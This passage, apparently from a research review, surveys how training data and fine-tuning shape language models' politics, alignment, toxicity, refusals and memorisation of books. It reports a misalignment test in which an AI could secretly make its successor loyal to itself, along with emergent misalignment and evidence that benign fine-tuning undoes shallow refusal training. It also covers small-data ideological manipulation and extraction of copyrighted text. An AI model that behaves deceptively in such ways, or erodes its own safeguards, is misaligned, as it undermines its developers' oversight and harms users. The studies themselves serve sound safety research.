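Having Qwen write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering had a larger effect. The log-odds at the final letter fell to +0.84, or 2.3 to 1, and the letters the model chose favoured China hardly more often than the other country. The forced-choice result may therefore exaggerate how strongly the model would favour China in an ordinary conversation.

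It is unclear whether post-training created the preference or made an existing one visible. A base model can answer with a letter without treating the prompt as a request for a judgement. Bladon and Bent accept that their test can't rule out hidden preferences in base models. Researchers face the same difficulty when a model scores at chance after unlearning.

A researcher could check this by adapting a relearning test. They would train Qwen's base version to answer multiple-choice questions that never mention a country, then repeat the scenarios. If a strong preference for China appeared, it would probably have come from pretraining.

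### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies measure different views in different models. A model that supports free childcare could take either side on whether China or Japan behaved better in a border dispute. The two results could both be correct if pretraining gives a model its leaning on welfare and post-training gives it a preference between countries.

Post-training also involves choosing data. Alibaba's post-training must have used examples, preferences or rewards of some kind, even though Bladon and Bent's title contrasts humans with data. Bladon and Bent can't determine from their study which of these mattered or whether anyone intended the result. Ceron and colleagues found the most one-sided political text in Olmo's post-training sets, which is also consistent with post-training having a large role.

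The disagreement is about how to interpret a weak signal from a base model. Ceron and colleagues see a faint leaning in the expected direction as a sign that pretraining has set the model's views, while Bladon and Bent see scores near zero as a sign that it hasn't. The two groups could settle part of this by testing Olmo 3 on the geopolitical scenarios, since its developers have released the model at each stage along with the training data.

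### Fine-tuning, preferences and stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models at intervals during post-training. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation). At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and GPT-4o classified each answer as for, against or neutral on the topic.

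Supervised fine-tuning on two common collections changed the answers quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the examples. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, a model known for cautious, neutral answers, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains generated instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive.

Training the three-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the increase came in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Since both runs started with identical weights, the training examples must have caused the difference, though neither dataset was designed to teach political views.

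Preference optimisation on two standard datasets then had much less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely changes the stances set in fine-tuning. But in their results, the methods SimPO and PPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and 0.20 respectively. Both shifts are larger than Alpaca's effect on stances on immigration.

The usual lack of movement seems to come mainly from the data. In DPO, the most common method of this kind that trains directly on pairs, the loss for each pair is

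loss = −log σ(β [log (p(better) / p₀(better)) − log (p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

In this formula, p is the probability the current model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before preference training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength. Training widens the gap between the better and worse answers. If both answers support immigration and differ only in length or tone, the model learns about length or tone. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the standard datasets were like this.

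They therefore generated 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. DPO raised the small Llama's support on immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers counted as better. When the opposing answers did, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because fine-tuning had left opposing answers improbable. PPO, which penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, changed almost nothing, and SimPO raised support by 0.15.

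So fine-tuning sets a model's stances only if the later preference data contains little political contrast, or the method keeps the model close to where it started. The study doesn't compare pretraining corpora, so it can't show how much the corpus contributes.

### When users' politics shape the feedback

Feedback from real users could supply the contrast that standard datasets lack. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated preferences based on American survey data. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's came from the reverse. The researchers chose this mix as a stress test and don't claim that any company's users are so divided.

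They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two Qwen2.5-1.5B copies disagreed on 41% of them, the GPT-OSS-20B copies on 21% and the Mistral-7B copies on 12%. In all five runs with each model, the copy given mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that Democrats favoured more. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on less than 4% of questions.

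Some of the disagreement could come from randomness in training, because the researchers didn't train two copies on the same feedback for comparison. An experiment with a smaller Qwen model gives a rough idea of how much. Its two copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on only 3.8% when both received feedback from the whole population. This was a single run, but it suggests that randomness explains little of the 31.9%. It also suggests that developers can reduce the disagreement by pooling feedback from all users.

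The feedback can also teach a model to match its answers to the user. In another single-run experiment, the team mixed Democratic and Republican preferences equally and labelled each with the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%. A developer would miss this difference if they tested the model without mentioning a party.

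### A few hundred examples can shift a model

Deliberately fine-tuning a model on very little text can change the political views it states. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) generated left- and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers that shared one topic and one leaning, then scored the models' answers from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning).

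Both models started out left-leaning and shifted readily in either direction. Some rightward shifts in GPT-3.5 came close to 2, the largest possible. As few as 100 examples had a clear effect, as did a mixture in which only 2% of the examples were partisan. GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also scored the results, so the scores could have been biased towards its own version of partisan writing. However, human annotators and two other models largely agreed with its judgements.

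Developers can also aim for positions between the two ends of the political spectrum. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three open models towards positions ranging from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning brought the models much closer to the intended positions, while adding explicit instructions in the prompt helped only slightly.

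These experiments achieve the intended effect with far less data than Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a single false claim. The comparison is loose, but the difference plausibly arises because pretraining has already exposed the model to arguments from many political positions. Fine-tuning only has to make some of those arguments more likely, whereas it has to teach an invented fact from scratch.

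### Spill-over to other topics

The drawback is that training on one political topic can also shift a model's views on others. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race, it also became strongly right-leaning on science. They had removed training questions that touched on other topics, so the model wasn't just repeating training answers about science. Törnberg and colleagues found something similar when they left one policy area out of the feedback. Qwen kept at least about two-thirds of its partisan gap in the omitted area, while Mistral did so consistently only on economic policy and welfare.

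In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether training data that looks harmless can have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry, academic prose. One version of the answers favoured free markets and another favoured intervention. Each version shifted the model's answers in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as holidays and food. The model's answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

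A developer could cause such a shift by accident. The team also wrote 50 answers like those a personnel consultant might give, which tended to attribute workplace problems to systems and structures. Training on them moved the model left about 90% as far as training on the left-leaning economics answers did. Even a deliberately balanced set of economics answers moved it somewhat to the right.

The averages don't show that some answers were extreme. When asked eight open questions about its views of particular social groups, the original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer, but the version trained on right-leaning economics did in 28% of samples. That version scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard mathematics test, so a check of general ability would not have revealed the problem.

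The effect was much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model, than in GPT-4.1, and even in GPT-4.1 the shift on independent survey questions was modest. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one.

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then responds as that person would on other subjects. This fits the finding that training on answers from a snobbish professor of music moved the model to the right on some topics and to the left on others.

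In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry trained models to like teams from either the American South or the coasts. Many of the models' political answers changed, but in no clear partisan direction. The models also contradicted themselves more often, so some of the changes may be noise.

Editing a single fact often fails to change a model's answers to related questions, whereas training on one political topic changes its answers to questions the developer never considered. In ordinary writing, particular opinions on taxes, crime and the environment tend to occur together. A model that learns these associations in pretraining can shift its views on one topic when it is trained on another. The pretraining corpus may therefore determine how a model's views are connected, even where fine-tuning determines which views it states.

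Graham and colleagues also offer a way to predict the spill-over without fine-tuning the model. They put five training examples in the original model's prompt and recorded how its answers changed. On economics, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other topics, it usually showed the right direction but underestimated the size, and it sometimes missed a shift. A developer can treat a change in this test as a warning, but seeing no change is only weak evidence that fine-tuning won't cause a shift.

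### Grok: a change of prompt and a plan to retrain

In public arguments about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, it is easy to confuse changing a prompt with changing a model. In February 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. The new prompt instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but said nobody had authorised it.

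Editing an instruction in the prompt takes effect immediately and doesn't change the weights. Removing the instruction removes its effect, and it doesn't affect anyone who runs the same weights with a different prompt.

In June 2025 Musk went much further and proposed using the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", then retraining the model on the result (Ngo, 2025). He said that other models had learned from "far too much garbage". He also invited users to submit "divisive facts" for the training data, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true (Business Today, 2025).

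The announcement is evidence of what Musk intended, but it doesn't show that xAI trained a model on a rewritten corpus, or that any later change in Grok's answers came from training on one.

The plan has a problem, because a model that rewrites a corpus adds its own leanings to the text. Musk had complained that Grok was repeating the views of established media, yet he wanted Grok to correct the corpus. A milder form of this problem affected talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, when its creators used a modern model to judge its answers.

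Post-training could also undo the effects of rewriting the corpus. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, ordinary instruction data changed a model's stances within the first tenth of fine-tuning, so a company could spend months correcting its corpus and then reintroduce the old leaning with a few thousand example answers. If the aim is only to change the opinions a chatbot states, the experiments suggest that fine-tuning would take far less work than rewriting the corpus, although the change may spread well beyond the intended topics.

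## Does the corpus or later training decide how a model behaves?

Developers usually set an assistant's behaviour, including which requests it refuses, in post-training. But the base model has already learned from many descriptions of how people and machines behave, which could make post-training easier or harder.

### Training models on text about AI

When a prompt begins with "You are an AI assistant", a base model continues with whatever its corpus makes probable for an AI assistant. The web contains plenty of text about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model misaligned, meaning inclined to act against the intentions of the people it works for.

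They compared models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in what their training data contained about AI. The baseline was the unfiltered model from the biology study by O'Brien and colleagues, with a new midtraining phase. For the filtered model, the team removed text about AI and about sinister non-human characters, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other models trained on the unfiltered data plus generated documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and the AI acts well in one set and badly in the other.

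The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its own successor. It can make the new model follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while it appears to comply. The score is

misalignment = questions on which the model picks the bad action ÷ all questions

averaged over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the two options swapped. A model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores 50%.

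For each of 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which are based on textbooks, so those questions test generalization. The last column of the table gives scores after post-training, with no system prompt.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, post-trained |
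|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Good examples at the end only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Good examples throughout training lowered the score from 45% to 9%, and they worked just as well on the textbook questions. But the 45% baseline is close to guessing, so the unfiltered model may have had little preference either way, and its score is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes a model misaligned. The fall to 31% after filtering is better evidence because only the text about AI had changed, though the team had the resources for only one training run per model.

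Adding the good examples only at the end of training changed the base model more than including them from the start, and used about a tenth as many generated tokens. The "at the end only" model was trained on one billion extra tokens after midtraining, half of them from generated documents. This resembles synthetic document fine-tuning more than a choice of pretraining corpus, so a developer could train an existing base model on such documents without repeating its earlier training.

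### What post-training left in place

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, using example answers and preference pairs from the Olmo 3 recipe. The model with good examples throughout scored 35.5 points lower than the unfiltered model before post-training and 21.7 points lower afterwards, so about 60% of the gap remained. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples scored 9.3% and the unfiltered model scored 33.5%, so about 70% of the gap remained.

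The good examples therefore had a lasting effect, but this post-training was a weak test of it. The safety data covered toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while the evaluation measured deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues attribute the slight rise from 9.2% to 13.2% in their best model to this mismatch. They also left out the reinforcement learning that Olmo 3 received.

Among other developers' finished models, Olmo 3 7B scored 15.2% on the article questions and its predecessor, Olmo 2 7B, scored 17.3%, or 7.7% with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt. Both are more capable than the experimental models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of post-training from those of a better base model. But it does show that a model can get a low score without the addition of thousands of documents about each test scenario.

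Strangely, the model trained on bad examples throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model, at 26.9% against 34.9%. When the team added the bad examples only at the end, the score after post-training was 45.7%. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference. The first model's score had already dropped early in midtraining, while it was still training on bad examples.

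The average score on seven standard tests of general ability fell slightly, from 49% to 45% with good examples throughout and to 47% with good examples at the end. The largest losses were on easy science questions (from 85% to 74%) and physical common sense (from 66% to 55%). The model with bad examples throughout averaged 46%, so the cause is probably the generated text or chance variation rather than the good behaviour in the examples.

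### Stories, principles and character

Each generated document describes an AI in a situation much like one of the test questions. But a developer who wants a model with good character needs its behaviour to carry over to situations that nobody wrote about.

Tice and colleagues used two broader collections of stories when midtraining filtered models. One had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name, whose conduct followed a written list of principles. Both did much worse than the targeted documents. But when the prompt told the model trained on the second collection to act as the virtuous being, it scored lower on misalignment than the unfiltered model, which suggests that a model can learn a character from stories and adopt it on request.

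The stories may have failed because most of their tokens describe scenery and plot, or because a model of this size can't apply a lesson from a river journey to the design of its successor. The targeted documents may have succeeded partly by teaching the model what answer an AI gives to this type of question.

Results from a personality questionnaire support the narrower reading, because post-training affected the models' general manner more than the targeted documents did. The documents barely changed the base models' scores on five broad traits, including openness and agreeableness. They lowered the scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on those traits.

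### Toxic text can make toxicity easier to remove

Removing bad examples from the corpus can help, as adding good ones can, but filtering out toxic language has a drawback. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognising it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked what this means for later training. They trained small Olmo models, with one billion weights, on mixtures of clean web text and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Every mixture had the same amount of clean text, about 20 billion tokens, while the share from 4chan varied up to a quarter. They trained two models on each mixture.

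Their explanation concerns how a model represents toxicity in its activations. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless feature, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts them 0.8 units along the harmless one. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 features, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding more examples of it reduced the overlap.

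Probes trained to detect toxic text were more accurate in the language models after training on 4chan. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more attention heads had highly accurate probes. This matters for steering, which pushes the activations of selected heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The next table shows the toxicity of the models' output on two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

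| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

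The base model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but every treatment left it the less toxic of the two. The advantage was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after DPO, and it began to shrink once 4chan text exceeded 10–15% of the training data.

Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the clean model's. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because the damage is then similar. On ToxiGen the 4chan model was still far less toxic, at 8.2 against 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts the two were about equal, at 14.3 and 13.3. Li and colleagues call a quarter of toxic text an exaggerated share and don't recommend it. They say developers would have to find the best amount by experiment.

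### Removing harmful text and training for refusal

Filtering has caused a similar problem with refusing harmful requests, which is a different behaviour from avoiding toxic language. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, they measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

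| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| + moderately harmful documents, rewritten | 33.6% |
| + refusals based on the most harmful documents | 25.1% |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest documents made the model comply slightly more often. Adding harmful material back in a safer form reduced compliance by a larger amount. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the moderately harmful documents to explain the danger or the history behind them. In one case, it turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

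Maini and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise is modest evidence for this, because documents scored 0 differ from the rest in more than their harmfulness. The later rows also add explicit lessons in refusing, which would probably help whatever else the corpus contained.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons entered training. They added these to a corpus of safe documents from the beginning, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, the base models that never received the additions were the least safe. This supports the earlier result, although several researchers worked on both studies. Starting after 20% or 60% produced the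 safest base models. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% was best.

Starting earlier also means adding more text in total, so timing and quantity vary together. But adding more text did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn such lessons better once it has a general grasp of language, but their experiments didn't test this.

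### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering the training data made models durably ignorant of specialised biology, but it didn't make them reliably polite or cautious. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies that don't depend on particular facts.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second half of this idea on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on raw text and one on filtered text. They fine-tuned both on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and separately put such examples in the prompt. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's activations on unwanted text, protected both models. They warn that results from models this small may not hold for large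 ones.

The failure with examples in the prompt resembles one in biology, where filtered models could answer questions once the prompt included the relevant paper. In both cases the prompt supplies what the filter removed. It has to supply less in the first case, because a few examples of compliance can work for any request, while a biology question needs the right paper.

Rathi and Radford's contrast between medicine and toxic language also fits the hypothesis, since unfamiliar words identify a medical question but not an insult.

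*Alignment Pretraining* is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis. Misalignment is a tendency, yet filtering out text about AI lowered the base model's misalignment score by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. After post-training, the difference on the article questions was between four and ten points, depending on the system prompt. Text about how AI behaves may be a middle case, because its vocabulary is distinctive enough for a blocklist to find it. It also contains something like knowledge of what an AI assistant is supposed to do.

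A direct test would remove specialised biology from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, then train otherwise identical models on the two copies. Researchers would then measure how much further training it takes to restore the biology knowledge in one model and the toxicity in the other. If the hypothesis is right, toxicity would return with much less training. The hypothesis would be wrong if both took about the same amount, or if the model trained without toxic text stayed non-toxic when given a few toxic examples in the prompt.

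Even that experiment wouldn't show whether rarity or the kind of target matters more, because specialised biology is both rarer and more precise than rudeness. To separate the two, researchers could filter out a precise fact that appears on thousands of pages and a general habit found on only one small forum. If the habit disappeared and the fact survived, rarity would matter more. None of these studies ran either experiment.

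### What fine-tuning achieves, and how it wears off

Fine-tuning quickly changes how a model responds. Maini and colleagues found that training on instructions and refusals reduced compliance with harmful requests to nearly zero in every model they tested, whatever its pretraining text. A developer who tested the models at that point would have seen no reason to change the corpus.

The differences appeared after the mathematics problems, when the rate of compliance nearly quadrupled in the model with standard pretraining and rose only slightly in the one with the safety data. One reason may be that refusal training is shallow. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

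log p(answer | request) = Σ log p(token | request, earlier tokens)

According to Qi and colleagues (2024), whom both papers on safety pretraining cite, safety training mostly changes the first few terms of this sum. If it lowers the probability that an answer opens with "Sure" from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged, anything that makes compliant openings likely again also brings back the rest of the answer. Mathematics examples always answer the question, so training on them could have this effect even though they contain nothing harmful.

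Researchers have also tried teaching models the same distinction at different stages of training. Korbak and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models, with about 100 million weights, on text labelled with scores for how well it matched human preferences. Maini and colleagues report that these models were less toxic than models fine-tuned after pretraining.

Their own version inserts a warning tag at random points in harmful documents, so that the model learns to predict the tag near such material. While the model writes, a search program keeps several continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. After the mathematics training, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests if the tags had been in its pretraining data, and about 30% if they had been only in its fine-tuning data.

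Part of the 22-point gap in favor of pretraining probably comes from other data, because the first model apparently also had the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons, which on their own had brought the rate down to 20%. Sam and colleagues also found that the search program was most effective when tagged text appeared from the beginning of pretraining, though it also refused slightly more harmless requests.

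### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also change far more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned assistants on answers containing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

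In one control condition, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code in general isn't responsible. In another, insecure code that the training data presented as educational didn't have it either, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The change seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it. Giving a student an example of a security flaw is helpful, but giving the same code to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious. A model that learns to write code like a careless or malicious person may answer other questions like one too. Graham and colleagues offered a similar explanation for how training on economics shifted a model's politics.

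Good examples in pretraining don't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment from a narrow set of bad examples. The documents' effect did last when the team later fine-tuned the models on harmless material to improve their abilities. The lack of protection matters in practice because MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whom Tice and colleagues cite, found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training.

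Tice and colleagues name activation steering and inoculation prompting as the best current defences, and both act late in training. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues proposed inoculation prompting in 2025. The developer adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the prompt during fine-tuning, then leaves it out when people use the model. The request can then account for the behaviour, much as the educational framing accounted for the insecure code.

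In Slocum and colleagues' experiments with false claims, instructions to pretend had a similar effect, but notices that a document was false did not. Context during training may therefore be better at containing a behavior than at keeping a model from learning a fact, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

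## What stops a model from repeating its training text word for word?

A model can recite a page of a novel only if its weights store the exact words and it produces them when someone asks. Developers can influence what the model stores by choosing its training corpus, or use refusals and filters to limit how much of the stored text reaches the user.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a piece of training text if someone could reconstruct that text from the model by any means, including examining its weights. Extraction is the narrower case of getting the model to output the text. If a model produces a long and distinctive passage that wasn't in its prompt, the words must have come from the weights. A failed attempt to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, because another prompt might have worked.

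The standard test uses 100 tokens of known training text. The model receives the first 50, and the researcher checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In the simplest version the model always picks the most probable next token, so the result is a plain yes or no. But chatbots usually pick at random among the probable tokens, and the same prompt can produce the passage once and something else the next time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the exact continuation:

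p(continuation) = p(t₁ | opening) × p(t₂ | opening, t₁) × … × p(t₅₀ | opening, t₁ … t₄₉)

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.98, it produces the whole continuation about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 0.90 per token, it does so about 0.5% of the time (0.90⁵⁰), some 70 times less often. A method can therefore make exact repetition rare by lowering each token's probability only slightly, while leaving most of the stored text in the weights.

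Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, which corresponds to an average probability of about 87% per token. When they tested Llama models on a novel that came out after training, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³%, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, so chance is a very poor explanation for anything above the threshold.

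Cooper and colleagues report from later work that a program searching for the most probable continuation can often produce even passages near the threshold almost word for word in a single attempt.

### Some books are stored almost whole

The team applied this test to 14 open models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They chose half at random and picked the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books whose authors were suing Meta. For each book, they moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extractable continuation.

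The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of those authors, Richard Kadrey. All three models trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
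| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Averaged over random passages from Books3, it had memorised only about 0.6%, yet it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average therefore doesn't show how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model generated the entire novel almost exactly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

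Low coverage can also be misleading. The team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Some books couldn't be extracted however long the opening was, so the model hadn't stored everything in its corpus.

### Fewer copies

Repetition is one reason for the differences between books. Web corpora contain the same text many times, as mirrored sites, reposted articles and pirated copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in a widely used corpus. They removed near-identical documents and long repeated strings, and models trained on the cleaned text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

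That study compared whole corpora. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested how many copies of a passage it takes for a model to memorize it. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included some inserted text, such as book passages, short biographies and test questions. The main set has eight models, one with and one without the insertions for each combination of 1 or 8 billion weights and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. The team randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that a passage's style or difficulty couldn't explain why the model remembered it.

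One of their measures is how well the model's loss separates text it trained on from text it didn't. The score is the probability that a random inserted item has a lower loss than a random item the team left out, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the corpus | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | MMLU questions |
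|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Memorisation was barely detectable after a single copy of a passage and unmistakable after 64. But a model can have a low loss on a passage without being able to recite it. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, memorisation showed in the loss at four copies, but exact repetition became detectable only at 16.

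Deduplication makes a model much less likely to repeat a text word for word, but it still leaves one copy in the training data. The size of the effect depends on the size of the model, because larger models memorised text from fewer copies. Hubble's largest model is small by commercial standards, so a developer can't assume that a single copy is harmless in a much larger model.

A developer can also reword the copies instead of deleting them. Wei and colleagues tried this with the biographies and the test questions. The 8-billion-weight model trained on many reworded biographies supplied personal details more accurately, when given only a person's name, than the one trained on exact copies. Rewording could therefore suit a developer who wants to keep facts without their original wording, but not one who wants to protect someone's privacy.

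### A larger corpus and an earlier place in it

Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and putting it early in training. They inserted the same text into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and as the number of copies increased, memorisation grew more slowly in the models trained on the larger set.

Dilution may work less well in practice than in the experiment, which held the number of copies constant while the corpus grew. A larger web crawl also collects more copies of popular text. Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models typically memorised more of particular books than older ones of similar size, even though Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the size of Hubble's larger corpus. Extra copies of those books in the newer corpora could explain this, but so could other changes in training.

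Another result from Hubble suggests that memorisation depends on the number of copies in the training data, and that a book's popularity matters little when that number is the same. Wei and colleagues removed documents that matched their insertions from the rest of the corpus, then inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often. The smaller models memorised both kinds about equally well, and the larger ones memorised the popular books only slightly better.

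To test whether the order of training matters, the team trained six more models with one billion weights each, inserting the text during only one half or one quarter of the run. The model given the text only in the first quarter hadn't memorised it by the end of training, while the model given it only in the last quarter memorised more than a model given it throughout.

Placing text early in training works only if the model later forgets it. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds, so some trace of the early text could remain that their prompts didn't bring out. Early placement also conflicts with the common practice of saving high-quality text for the last phase of pretraining. Putting well-edited books in that phase would increase the risk that the model copies them.

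### When a book is gone but its sentences remain

Leaving a book out of the corpus is the only one of these data choices meant to keep the book's text out of the weights completely. It can fail because much of the text may also appear in reviews, school essays, fan sites, speeches and collections of quotations.

Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that didn't train on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They could extract text from only four small parts of the book. Those parts contained famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which Phi 4 had very probably learned from other sources. The exclusion worked for Coates's own prose, since the model produced none of it even when given 800 tokens of context.

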